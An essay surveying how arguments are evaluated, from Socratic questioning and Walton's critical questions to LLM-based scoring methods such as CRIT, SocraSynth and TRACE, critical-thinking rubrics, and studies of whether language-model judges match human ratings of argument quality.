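Most of the published objections concern whether Socrates really held these views. According to *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), no other contributor to the debate attributes all of them to him. Richard Kraut, Ronald Polansky, and Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith argued that Socrates didn't or couldn't hold some of them, and Vlastos made concessions in response to Kraut. *Socrates and Gregory Vlastos* objects that the elenchus is not the only arbiter of moral truth. Other scholars doubt that Socrates had a single method at all, according to Penn State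 University Press's description of a collection of essays on that dispute.

An evaluator needs to know whether the assumption is true, whoever held it. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought something like it was true. In *Plato's Philosopher*, an essay in the London Review of Books, he acknowledged that the elenchus, "viewed logically", only demonstrates inconsistency. But he believed that Plato returned to it late in life as a way to reach "truth by way of consistency", and his own theory of language gave him reasons to approve. According to that theory, we can't understand what people mean unless we take most of their beliefs to be true. False beliefs are then surrounded by true ones, so someone who removes the inconsistencies will tend to end up with true beliefs on most large matters.

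Davidson's version is more plausible than the one Vlastos attributed to Socrates, but it is much less useful in a dispute. Two people who disagree about surrogacy share a great many true beliefs about babies, hospitals and contracts. Each may also have a view on surrogacy that is consistent with their other beliefs. If the assumption Vlastos described holds, at least one of them has a hidden contradiction, but nobody knows which questions would reveal it or when to stop asking.

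Fiore describes a continuing disagreement about whether the elenchus, Socrates' method of questioning, leads to knowledge or only refutes. An evaluator is safer assuming that it only refutes. She learns that the arguer has to withdraw something, and can then ask which admission the arguer would rather give up.

### Questions that come with the argument

An evaluator usually can't question an essay's author the way Socrates questioned Cephalus, so they need some way to decide which questions the essay should have answered. The 2008 book *Argumentation Schemes*, by the philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, provides one. It catalogues about sixty common patterns of argument and lists critical questions for each that show how an argument of that kind can fail.

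Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, illustrate two of the schemes with arguments about sunscreen:

| Scheme | Argument | Some critical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Dr Smith says nobody needs sunscreen in May, so you don't need any today | Is Dr Smith an expert on skin? Do other experts agree? Could he be biased? What exactly did he say? Does it fit the evidence about the sun in May? |
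| Analogy | I was fine without sunscreen yesterday, so you will be fine today | Is the weather the same? Will you be outside as long? Is your skin like mine? Has there been a similar day when I did need it? |

An argument that fits a scheme provisionally supports its conclusion, but a bad answer to a critical question can remove that support. If Dr Smith turns out to be a doctor of music, his opinion no longer supports the conclusion. The answer also shows that the fault is in the choice of expert, whereas a contradiction would not show where the fault is.

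Critical questions also limit the evaluator's freedom to invent objections, because the questions depend on the kind of argument the writer chose. An evaluator who hates the conclusion should ask Dr Smith's defenders the same questions as one who likes it. But evaluators still have to identify the kind of argument and decide which answers are good enough, and a hostile evaluator may be harder to satisfy.

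The theoretical lists also leave out some valid questions. In an earlier paper, *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), Calvo Figueras and Agerri found that language models produced others, many of them about evidence, consequences and definitions. They recommended combining the lists with the models' questions.

### A competition to ask useful questions

In *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*, Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues (2025) describe a competition they organised in 2025 to test how well language models could write critical questions. Each system read a short passage from a real debate and produced three questions. The organisers' collection contained 220 such passages and nearly 5,000 questions, some built from Walton's templates and some written by a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers had labelled a question "useful" if its answer could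 challenge an argument in the passage, "unhelpful" if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and "invalid" if it missed the argument altogether.

In one passage, a speaker in a BBC radio debate argues that money flowed out of industry because capitalism in the developed world "wasn't generating sufficient surpluses". A useful question is how to define and measure a sufficient surplus, since the argument depends on surpluses having been insufficient. Asking what "the developed world" means is labelled unhelpful, and asking whether the argument supports socialist policies is labelled invalid.

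Thirteen teams submitted results on 34 passages they hadn't seen. The best system produced useful questions 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 52.9 percent for the better of the organisers' two simple baselines. Three of the top four teams reported that Walton's schemes helped. Others found no benefit, and one found that the schemes made its questions formulaic. The winning team got its best results by generating some questions with the schemes and some without, as Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*.

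Choosing good questions proved harder than writing them. Favero and colleagues had one model write eight questions about each passage and another choose the best three. In a test with small open models, 59.3 percent of the chosen questions were useful, compared with 55.9 percent for a random choice. A perfect selector would have reached 93.5 percent, so the eight questions nearly always included enough useful ones, but the model often failed to choose them.

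Calvo Figueras and Agerri found a similar weakness when they asked three models to label questions directly. No model's agreement with people exceeded 0.1, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The two human annotators reached 0.54 with each other, so the task is hard for people too. The models were much better at matching a new question to one that a person had already labelled.

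All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But the results suggest that any evaluator that invents its own questions may ask one that would defeat the argument and seven that wouldn't, and give them all the same weight.

### Letting the arguer answer

When a language model wrote the argument, an evaluator can question it directly, as Socrates questioned Cephalus. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) did this in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, using nine models and 200 moral dilemmas chosen because they had no clearly preferred answer. Each model gave a verdict and its reasons. A judge model identified the scheme that the reasons followed and adapted the scheme's critical questions to the dilemma, and the original model answered them. Two judge models then scored the answers on Govier's criteria of acceptability,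 relevance and good grounds.

The judges did not score the verdict, so two models could reach opposite verdicts and both do well. All nine models defended their reasoning at a level well above the minimum. Most failures came from insufficient grounds. These failures were more common in hedged answers but were unrelated to answer length. The questioning also revealed that some defences contradicted themselves or relied on false premises.

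In this experiment, Henselmans and colleagues questioned the reasoning a model produced before its verdict separately from the justification it gave afterwards. For every model they could compare, the two followed different schemes in at least a fifth of the dilemmas, and the earlier reasoning held up better under questioning. An evaluator who reads only the final essay may therefore be grading a weaker argument than the one that led to the conclusion. For some models, though, the "reasoning" was only a summary supplied by the company that runs the model, and such summaries can misrepresent the original reasoning.

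The judges also recorded whether a model kept a stable position, but the researchers left this out of the quality score. A change of position may be a way of dodging the question or a response to a good objection. If Cephalus had given up his definition, as Socrates wanted, he would have scored badly for stability.

Being well above the minimum is a low standard. The judges were also two of the nine models in the study. They agreed 89.6 percent of the time on whether a defence had failed, but this is less impressive if failures were rare, since two judges who seldom fail anyone will usually agree.

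### CRIT: cross-examination as arithmetic

Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, had already tried to reduce the questioning of a text to a fixed procedure. Chang (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method*, calls it CRIT, for Critical Reading Inquisitive Template. It is a series of prompts for a language model, originally GPT-3:

1. Find the document's conclusion.
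2. Find the reasons that support it.
3. For each reason, ask what the evidence is and whether it is a theory, an opinion, statistics or a claim from another source. Rate how strongly the reason supports the conclusion (its validity) and how credible its source is, each from 1 to 10. If the evidence is a claim from another source, find that source and run CRIT on it.
4. Find rival reasons, meaning reasons against the conclusion.
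5. Rate the rival reasons in the same way.
6. Combine the ratings into a final score.

In two further steps, the model justifies its ratings and considers how the argument would fare in a different time or place. Chang describes step 3 as the method of elenchus, but the model only gives its opinion of each reason, whereas Socrates drew out further admissions and derived a contradiction. The search for rival reasons is closer to Ralph Johnson's requirement that an argument deal with the standard objections.

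Chang demonstrates the procedure on a paragraph from a critical-thinking textbook, which argues that the state should regulate advertising aimed at children. GPT-3 found three reasons, and when asked for an objection to the weakest of them it supplied one rival reason:

| Reason | Validity | Source credibility | Product, as a fraction of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies make advertisements look like cartoons | 8 | 8 | 0.64 |
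| Children can't tell them apart and don't understand cost | 9 | 9 | 0.81 |
| The advertisements often promote unhealthy food | 9 | 9 | 0.81 |
| Rival: such regulation is hard to put into practice | 6 | 6 | 0.36 |

The two ratings are identical in every row, though they are supposed to measure different things. The paragraph also cites no sources whose credibility GPT-3 could have rated. Both ratings probably reflect a single overall assessment of each reason.

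The final score is 75 percent, which is the average of the three supporting products. Chang explains that the rival reason was dismissed because of its low validity, but gives no rule for how low is too low. His general formula doesn't dismiss anything. It adds up the products for all the reasons, rivals included, and divides by the number of reasons. The outline of the algorithm mentions a "weighted sum" without specifying the weights. The same ratings can therefore produce very different scores:

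| Treatment of the rival reason | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it, as in the worked example | (0.64 + 0.81 + 0.81) ÷ 3 | 75% |
| Add it, as in the general formula | (2.26 + 0.36) ÷ 4 | 65.5% |
| Subtract it | (2.26 − 0.36) ÷ 4 | 47.5% |
| Subtract it with triple weight | (2.26 − 1.08) ÷ 6 | 20% |

An editor who accepts anything above 60 percent would print the article under half of these rules. The triple weight isn't absurd either, because a reader might think a law nobody can enforce is useless, however good the reasons for it.

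The general formula has a worse problem, because it counts objections as support. An objection rated 10 for both validity and credibility would raise the score to 81.5 percent, while one rated 1 for both would lower it to 57 percent. Subtracting objections would fix this, but averaging is a problem even without them, because deleting the decent reason about cartoons would raise the score from 75 to 81 percent. In probability theory, by contrast, an independent reason with a likelihood ratio above 1 always adds some support.

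The list of steps is still useful. A reader who follows it will find the conclusion, check where the evidence comes from and look for objections, which is more than most readers do. Problems arise when the answers are combined into a single number. Chang wrote that the reliability of GPT-3's credibility ratings "remains to be validated". His pilot study mainly compared sending the prompts one at a time with sending them together, and did not test whether the scores were right.

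### SocraSynth and "reasonableness over truth"

A year later, *SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024) made CRIT part of a larger system. Two language models argue opposite sides of a question while a human moderates. The moderator sets a "contentiousness" level, which starts at 0.9 and falls after each round, so that the debaters begin as opponents and finish by looking for common ground. Other language models then use CRIT to score the two sides.

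These judges are supposed to assess whether the arguments are reasonable, not whether they are true. Chang reasons that absolute objectivity is hard to define in philosophical debate, and that judging reasonableness should make the scores more impartial, more consistent and less subjective. He adds that some questions have no clear-cut answer, such as whether Elon Musk should have bought Twitter.

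The point about Musk is sound, but the claim about subjectivity is much weaker. A judge who declines to rule on the conclusion keeps one opinion out of the score, but still has to form opinions about how strong each reason is and how much each objection matters. Two judges could disagree about all of that even if they agreed about Musk. One could measure whether reasonableness scores are more consistent than truth scores, but *SocraSynth* does not compare them.

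Its main case study is a debate about regulating the use of language models in academic research. GPT-4 played both sides, with Agent A for regulation and Agent B against. Three OpenAI models scored their closing statements on five topics, once with A presenting the arguments and B the counterarguments, and once the other way round:

| Judge | A argues, B counters | B argues, A counters |
|---|---|---|
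| text-davinci-003 | A 37, B 32 | A 38, B 38 |
| GPT-3.5 | A 36, B 33 | A 39, B 36 |
| GPT-4 | A 39, B 32 | A 38, B 33 |

Chang writes that A won with all three judges in both arrangements and that this "bolsters confidence in the CRIT evaluation", but by the totals A won five times and tied once. Reversing the roles was a good check, and A mostly kept its lead. But text-davinci-003 raised its score for B's case on data privacy from 5 to 9 when B switched from countering to arguing, which is a large change for a judge meant to assess reasons.

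A's lead could mean that A had better arguments, or that all three judges favoured regulation. Nothing in the experiment separates these explanations, because no person scored the debate independently. GPT-4 was also both a debater and a judge, despite the paper's statement that the judges differ from the debaters. (Whether a more varied panel would cancel out such biases is a separate question.)

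In another case study, GPT-4 and Google's Bard debated a patient's diagnosis from a list of symptoms. Bard began with jaundice and GPT-4 with hepatitis, and after two rounds Bard agreed that hepatitis was the more specific diagnosis, which matched the label in the dataset. The result is sensible, since jaundice is often a symptom of hepatitis. But this is a single case with a recorded answer, so it gives no evidence that judges can assess reasonableness when there is no such answer. The remaining experiment varied the contentiousness level, and GPT-4 became more conciliatory at lower levels.

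### The return of truth through source credibility

CRIT's credibility ratings also depend on judgments about truth. A source is credible to the extent that its claims are usually true, so rating one requires some view about which claims are true. *SocraSynth*'s judges leave aside whether language models should be regulated, but they still have to judge whether the sources in the debate are reliable.

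This is unavoidable, and mostly desirable, since an evaluator who ignored reliability would have to treat a medical journal and a horoscope alike. But on a contested question, people's views of the sources often depend on their views of the answer. Suppose two research groups publish conflicting studies of how surrogate mothers fare. A judge who already thinks surrogacy is harmful has some reason to suspect that the group reporting good outcomes made a mistake. If she therefore gives its study a credibility of 4 instead of 8, the essay that relies on it loses half its marks because of her opinion of the conclusion, even though she scored only reasonableness, as instructed.

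An evaluator can limit this by rating a source on its record, methods and interests before reading its conclusions. In CRIT, the model instead reads the whole argument before rating the sources.

### TRACE: sorting the claims before testing them

In July 2026 Chang took a different approach in *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), which states that "no objective scalar of reasoning quality exists". *TRACE* keeps CRIT's questions but no longer treats one combined number as the result. The model fills in a structured record of the argument's claims, support, remaining objections and missing evidence, then gives a verdict of accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject. The record still includes scores, but they measure only how well the argument complies with a declared set of rules.

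The main change is that the model has to work out what kind of claim it is dealing with before testing it. Chang and Chang use the argument that pupils who take music lessons do better in mathematics, so schools should fund music in order to raise mathematics results. They separate three claims:

| Claim | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who take music lessons score higher in mathematics | Statistical | Accept for now, if the data support it |
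| Funding music lessons would raise those scores | Causal | Defer, because the evidence shows only a correlation |
| Schools should therefore fund music lessons | Practical | Reject as it stands, because it depends on the causal claim |

The evaluator can find the weak point by asking Walton's questions for arguments from correlation to cause. Richer or more involved parents might both pay for music lessons and help with homework, or children who are good at mathematics might be more likely to take up music. Experiments could distinguish between these possibilities, and researchers who have run them have generally not found that music training improves other school subjects. CRIT might have given the whole argument 70 percent, but the argument's author can see from the TRACE verdicts what to fix. She could defend music lessons for their own sake, or find evidence that they cause the improvement.

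Chang and Chang also treat objections more sensibly. They use a rule from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, under which an argument is accepted only if accepted arguments defeat every objection to it. A supporter of music lessons might reply to the objection about parents that some studies take family income into account. In the example, these studies account for income only partly, so the reply fails and the argument is rejected. Under this rule, a strong objection can no longer raise the score, and ten weak reasons can't outweigh it. Someone still has to judge whether a reply is good enough, because the rule doesn't cover that.

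Another improvement concerns unstated premises. The argument about music assumes that the lessons cause the higher scores, although its author never says so. TRACE labels each part of an argument according to whether the author stated it, supplied it in answer to a question, or left the evaluator to fill it in. This separates a premise that Cephalus adds to the argument by answering Socrates from one that an essay marker supplies herself. The marker's addition improves only her own reconstruction, but a generous marker could easily give the writer credit for it.

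Questioning can't produce evidence that nobody has gathered. Chang and Chang state this as a formal proposition about causal claims. If the only available evidence is correlations, and nobody grants further assumptions, no debate, however long, can justify a stronger causal conclusion than those correlations already allow. Questioning can show that an experiment is missing, but someone has to run the experiment to get the evidence.

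TRACE has no experimental results yet. Chang and Chang plan to compare it with their older method, in which CRIT scores a debate, and they list some results that would count against TRACE. One is that a model writing the whole record in a single pass does just as well at a similar cost.

They also concede that the automatic checks test whether a record is consistent, not whether it is true. A model that invents a study can describe it in the right fields, give it a credible source and pass every check. The main safeguard is that each entry must record its source, so somebody can look for the study and find that it doesn't exist.

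## What do critical-thinking rubrics measure?

Universities used rubrics to mark students' critical thinking long before TRACE, and researchers have tested how consistently graders apply some of them. Graders can often learn to agree on scores, but showing what those scores measure is harder.

### Four ways to mark reasoning

Some rubrics apply to almost any essay. The *Holistic Critical Thinking Scoring Rubric* (Facione and Facione, 1994) describes four levels of thinking, and the grader assigns one to the whole piece. At the top level, the writer interprets evidence accurately, identifies the main reasons on both sides, evaluates rival views and "fair-mindedly follows where evidence and reasons lead". At the two lowest levels, the writer "maintains or defends views based on self-interest or preconceptions". Graders can only guess at such motives, and they more easily suspect preconceptions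 behind conclusions they reject.

The American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) publishes the *Critical Thinking VALUE Rubric* (2026), which teams of academics first wrote between 2007 and 2009. It scores students from 1 to 4 on each of five skills: explaining the issue, using evidence, examining context and assumptions, taking a position, and drawing conclusions. Under evidence, students who take experts' views "as fact, without question" get 1, while a 4 requires them to question experts thoroughly. Under position, a "simplistic and obvious" thesis gets 1 and an "imaginative" one can get 4. These criteria may suit a seminar, but sometimes the experts are right and the obvious answer is correct.

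The rubric also gives only a 2 when a conclusion fits the evidence because "information is chosen to fit the desired conclusion". An essay that quotes only the two witnesses out of four who support its conclusion deserves that score, but a scorer would have to know about the other two to give it. AAC&U intends the rubric for assessing learning across an institution, "not for grading".

In the Ennis-Weir test, which Robert Ennis and Eric Weir published in 1985, every student criticises the same argument. The argument is a letter to a newspaper in the fictional town of Moorburg, and its writer wants to ban street parking between 2 and 6 in the morning. In one paragraph the writer complains about the afternoon rush hour, which the ban wouldn't affect. In another, the writer relies on a one-day experiment by the chief of police. Students comment on each of the eight paragraphs and then on the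 whole letter, and graders follow a manual that describes what to look for in each comment.

Richard Paul and Linda Elder proposed nine standards for good thinking: clarity, accuracy, precision, relevance, depth, breadth, logic, significance and fairness. The Foundation for Critical Thinking, which promotes their approach, offers an essay test in which students identify a passage's purpose, assumptions and conclusions, among other things, and then evaluate its reasoning.

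The four instruments treat accuracy very differently:

| Instrument | What the grader scores | Where accuracy comes in |
|---|---|---|
| The Faciones' rubric | One level for the whole piece | Whether the writer interprets the evidence correctly |
| AAC&U's rubric | Five rows | No row covers it |
| Ennis-Weir test | Comments on a fixed letter | Whether the student finds the letter's faults |
| Paul and Elder's standards | Up to nine qualities | One standard asks whether a claim is true and how to check it |

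Only Paul and Elder make the truth of claims a separate standard. The Faciones tell graders to set aside the writer's content knowledge when scoring critical thinking. A grader who follows that instruction has no clear way to penalise a falsehood that the writer has interpreted and discussed well. Similarly, an essay on surrogacy that discusses a survey thoughtfully could earn top marks in all five rows of AAC&U's rubric even if the survey found the opposite of what the essay reports.

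### How far graders agree

An instrument is reliable if it gives consistent results, for example when different people rate the same answer (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Critical Thinking*). The Ennis-Weir test has a good record. *Supplement to the Test/Manual Entitled The Ennis-Weir Critical Thinking Essay Test* (Ennis, 2005) lists inter-rater reliability figures for ten groups of students. They range from 0.58 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and only a group of primary-school children fell below 0.72. Such figures are usually correlations, which stay high even if one grader is consistently harsher than the other.

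Graders of Paul and Elder's essay test also agree fairly well. When 100 volunteers took a version of it online, the graders' agreement was moderate to good on single items and excellent on total scores. The guidance for the Faciones' rubric emphasises training but gives no agreement figure. Insight Assessment's *The Holistic Critical Thinking Scoring Rubric*, a later edition, warns that the ratings are only as valid as the raters. It also says that rating tools are generally considered weaker measures than standardised tests, though Insight Assessment sells such tests.

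AAC&U's family of rubrics has a weaker record. According to *Improving Reliability in Assessing Integrative Learning Using Rubrics* (2023), earlier research found low agreement between graders using the integrative learning rubric. *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability* (Szafran, 2017) examines a university that used a version of the written communication rubric on 113 assignments. Two graders scored each assignment on five dimensions. If they differed by more than a point, a third grader scored it too, and the university usually discarded the score furthest from the others.

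The university calculated reliability from the scores that remained and got an average of 0.67, close to the 0.70 that social scientists often require. Szafran recalculated it from the original pairs of scores and got 0.31. He also put random numbers through the university's procedure and got an average reliability of 0.64.

A second panel at the same university reached 0.75 with the same rubric, similar training and different assignments. Szafran's best explanation is that some members had defended their practice marks forcefully, which led to a productive discussion of the criteria. The discussion may have clarified the rubric, but a panel could also agree by deferring to its most confident member. Markers of the Ennis-Weir test have less room to defer in this way, because every test-taker criticises the same letter and the manual describes its faults.

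### Do the scores reflect more than writing skill?

Students usually take these tests in writing, so good writers may have an advantage unrelated to reasoning. Ennis's figures give rough evidence of this. The Ennis-Weir scale runs from −9 to 29, and college students without critical-thinking lessons averaged about 11. Three groups of college students writing in a second language averaged 1.3, while fifth-graders in rural Pennsylvania averaged 4.7. The fifth-graders are unlikely to have been better reasoners, so the test must partly measure command of English. Ennis says that results for non-native speakers aren't comparable with the others.

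The scores also depend on something besides language. In one study, 36 Asian women at a junior college took a one-year intensive English course, and about half of them also had 18 hours of critical-thinking lessons. Those with the extra lessons averaged 6.6 on the test, and the others averaged 0.6. The researchers tested the women only at the end, so the groups may have differed from the start. In another study, average scores fell after six weekly lessons in persuasive writing, from 7.8 to 5.7 in one group and from 6.6 to 5.0 in the other. That would be surprising if the test measured only persuasive writing.

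Some of the gains from critical-thinking lessons may just come from test practice. Jamaican schoolgirls who had been taught critical thinking scored 7.8, compared with 1.4 for a control group, but their lessons had closely followed the form and content of the test.

There is little evidence that a high score predicts anything outside the test. Ennis thought the results were generally consistent with the test measuring what it should, but that there were too few well-controlled studies to be sure. Among the 100 volunteers, scores on Paul and Elder's test correlated strongly with scores on a comparison test, which makes it less likely that either test measures something idiosyncratic. But scores on two written tests could correlate partly because both reward good writing, and the correlation doesn't show that high scorers weigh evidence better at work or when they vote.

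### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

Computer scientists who wanted programs to assess arguments needed criteria that apply to any text. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveyed theories of argument from Aristotle to pragma-dialectics and organised their criteria into 15 dimensions. One is overall quality, three are main dimensions, and 11 are parts of those three.

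| Main dimension | Definition | Agreement between the two closest raters | Correlation with overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | The premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Effectiveness | The text persuades its audience of the author's position, or strengthens existing agreement | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Reasonableness | The text helps to resolve the issue, sufficiently and in a way the audience accepts | 0.50 | 0.86 |

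Cogency combines the informal logicians' three criteria. "Reasonableness" has a special meaning here, taken mainly from pragma-dialectics. It depends on what the audience accepts as well as on the quality of the reasons. One of its parts, global sufficiency, requires the author to rebut the foreseeable objections.

Three expert raters scored 304 short texts from online debate sites as low, medium or high on every dimension. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In a pilot with simpler guidelines, seven raters had reached an alpha of at most 0.22 on any dimension. The refined guidelines helped, but all three raters still gave the same reasonableness score to only 41 percent of the texts. Three people choosing at random would give the same score 11 percent of the time.

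The scores also show that a text needed little rebuttal to be rated reasonable. The raters scored 231 texts low on global sufficiency, which covers how well a text answers objections, and only one high. But they scored 178 texts medium or high on reasonableness, so at least 105 of those texts had scored low on global sufficiency.

High ratings didn't require accuracy either. One text argued for banning plastic water bottles partly because "big companies get 1000% of the profit". This is impossible as written, though the author may have meant a large markup. Two of the three raters still gave the text top marks for the acceptability of its premises and for overall quality.

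### One impression or three?

The raters' scores for the three main dimensions were closely correlated, at 0.81 for cogency and effectiveness, 0.78 for cogency and reasonableness, and 0.75 for effectiveness and reasonableness. Each rater's scores for different qualities matched closely, while different raters' scores for the same quality matched only moderately. Alpha and correlation aren't strictly comparable, partly because alpha also falls when one rater is consistently harsher. Still, we would expect this pattern if each rater formed one overall impression of a text and based all three scores on it, which psychologists call a halo effect.

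The correlations have more innocent explanations. People who choose good reasons may also be good at persuading others and answering them. The dimensions' definitions overlap too, since a text with irrelevant premises is unlikely to help resolve an issue. Wachsmuth and colleagues took the correlations as support for their taxonomy, because the theories they surveyed predict that the dimensions depend on one another.

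The scores on the other dimensions suggest that raters didn't base everything on a single impression. Clarity correlated only 0.45 with overall quality, and emotional appeal only 0.30, partly because most texts received a medium score on both. Still, the raters don't seem to have rewarded clear writing indiscriminately. They may have formed one impression of the argument and a partly separate one of the style. On this evidence, it would be risky to conclude much from a small difference between a text's cogency and reasonableness scores.

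### How well do language models reproduce human ratings?

Language models have been rating arguments on these dimensions for several years. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) compared models' ratings with people's on all 15. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin instead asked models which of two arguments was better. People find it easier to be consistent when comparing two arguments than when scoring one.

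The study used 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, arranged into 13,952 pairs. A crowdworker had already judged each pair separately on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, choosing the better argument or declaring a tie. Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then made the same comparisons three times, and the majority answer counted.

Ocampo and colleagues turned these choices into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a strength. The predicted chance that one argument beats another is the first argument's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so an argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. The model uses the strengths that best fit all the choices.

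Llama-70B came closest to the human answers when its prompt included three example comparisons:

| Judge | Same answer as the crowdworker | Correlation with the human ranking | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 53% | 0.47 | 0.493 |
| Always answering "A" | 46–48%, depending on the dimension | 0.10 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Random answers | 36% | −0.02 | 0.29 |

The kappa of 0.493, which Ocampo and colleagues call moderate agreement, can't have its usual meaning. Cohen's kappa is supposed to remove agreement due to chance, so a judge that always gives the same answer should get 0, but here it gets more than 0.4. If we take the 36 percent from random answers as the chance level, Llama-70B's kappa would be about 0.27. The ranking is better evidence that the model has learned something, because always answering "A" produces almost no correlation with the human ranking.

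Only one crowdworker judged each pair, and a second might often have disagreed, so nobody knows how closely the models could have matched human judgments. But the models agreed with one another much more than with people. The ranking by Qwen2.5-72B, which comes from a different company than Llama-70B, correlated 0.83 with Llama-70B's ranking and only 0.46 with the crowdworkers'. Careless crowdworkers could explain part of this gap. The models may also share a standard that differs from the crowdworkers'.

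Detailed instructions helped little. When the prompt explained the parts of each dimension, the correlation between Llama-70B's scores and people's scores rose only from 0.44 to 0.47, and several smaller models did worse.

Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, tested eleven models on 46 tasks from 33 earlier datasets. Nine of the tasks concern argument quality. They include choosing the better of two arguments, rating how reasonable an argument is, and deciding whether a claim could be improved by revising it. The measure, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. GPT-4.1 did best, with the following averages when its prompts included examples:

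| Skill | GPT-4.1's score |
|---|---|
| Assessing perspectives, such as whether a text is for or against | 0.664 |
| Finding arguments and their parts in a text | 0.597 |
| Recognising patterns of reasoning, such as fallacies | 0.560 |
| Assessing quality | 0.477 |

Ajjour and colleagues conclude that quality is the hardest skill for language models, partly because larger models improved little on it. The averages don't account for differences in the number of possible labels, so they are only a rough guide to difficulty.

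One of the nine tasks uses ratings from Wachsmuth and colleagues' experts. GPT-4.1 scored 0.504 on it without extra training. Smaller models trained on those ratings reached at most 0.562, and DeepSeek-R1-32b did equally well after training only on other tasks. The experts often disagreed with each other, and a model can't reliably reproduce such ratings, so their disagreement probably explains part of the shortfall. Today's best models would probably score higher, since both studies used much weaker ones.

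### Scoring moral reasoning by checklist

MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the broad dimensions with more than 23,000 small criteria from experts, spread across 1,000 moral scenarios. The criteria cover whether a response identifies the relevant moral considerations, weighs the trade-offs and gives advice that someone could act on. The score doesn't depend on matching a correct verdict, because many of the dilemmas have more than one defensible answer.

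Suppose a nurse asks whether to report a colleague's mistake. Judges may disagree about how reasonable a response is overall, but they can agree much more easily on whether it mentions the risk to future patients. A checklist therefore makes the score depend less on a single overall impression, though someone still has to choose the criteria and decide how much each should count. A response could also mention every consideration on the list but weigh them badly.

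Chiu and colleagues found that models' results on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks didn't predict how well they did on MoReBench. This suggests that MoReBench measures something other than general ability, but doesn't establish that it measures good moral judgment.

### The same scores for different reasons

A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as reasonableness. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct it is supposed to measure. Construct validity is unrelated to the logical validity of an argument. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that people have adopted LLM judges before establishing that the judges' scores have construct validity.

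Most studies offer convergent validity, meaning that the model's scores correlate with human scores for the same quality. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human scores may be poor. They also want discriminant validity, meaning that a score for one quality doesn't reflect another. They cite Hu and colleagues, who found that models often follow their own reading of a criterion instead of the prompt's definition, and that they confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance.

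Researchers can be loose about how they define a criterion. In SummEval, a widely used collection of human-rated summaries, raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 by asking whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that used LLM judges on it. One had its own definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but contrasted fluency with "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. The third gave no definition. If a judge's scores match the human scores under all these instructions, the definition can't be what produces the match.

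Given the correlations that Wachsmuth and colleagues found, a judge that ignored cogency and perfectly reproduced one of their raters' effectiveness scores would typically have a correlation of about 0.81 with that rater's cogency scores. That is far above the 0.47 that Llama-70B achieved on different data, so even a much closer match with human cogency scores wouldn't show that a judge was assessing the premises rather than the persuasiveness of the text.

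Someone who only wants to predict what human raters would say may not care whether a judge measures persuasiveness or the quality of the reasons. If the two nearly always occur together, a judge that measures the wrong one will still give useful marks. The difference starts to matter when writers learn what earns high marks, because they can then make a text more persuasive without improving its reasons.

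The overall impression behind a set of scores could also include the judge's opinion of the conclusion. Comparing the judge's scores with human scores wouldn't reveal this if the human raters shared that opinion.

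## Can judges rate an argument apart from its conclusion?

Someone who opposes surrogacy may sincerely think that essays in favour of it are badly argued. Scoring reasonableness therefore makes sense only if judges can mostly keep their opinion of the conclusion from affecting how they rate the reasons. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of rated arguments on the thesis that, on philosophical questions, evaluating arguments is "less contentious and subjective" than evaluating conclusions. A good deal of psychological evidence suggests otherwise.

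Cooper and colleagues illustrate the thesis with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most overall good. Suppose Alice defends the theory and Bob could object in two ways. He might say that our moral intuitions depend on more than consequences, since many people would divert a runaway tram towards one person to save five but wouldn't push a man in front of it to save the same five. Or he might say that the theory breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the tram objection is aimed at something more central and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the infinity objection hardly matters if Alice said at the start that she was discussing only finite cases.

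Cooper and colleagues add that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is good evidence that people can agree on which arguments deserve attention, but weaker evidence that they agree on how strong those arguments are. For example, many philosophers who know the same arguments about free will disagree because they weigh them differently.

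### Seven scores for a critique

The 2025 version of the dataset contains 442 texts that defend some position, and 951 critiques of them. The topics include ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Books, blogs and students' coursework supplied many of the positions, and language models wrote about half of the critiques. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

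| Scale | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing? |
| Single issue | Does it stick to one point? |
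| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

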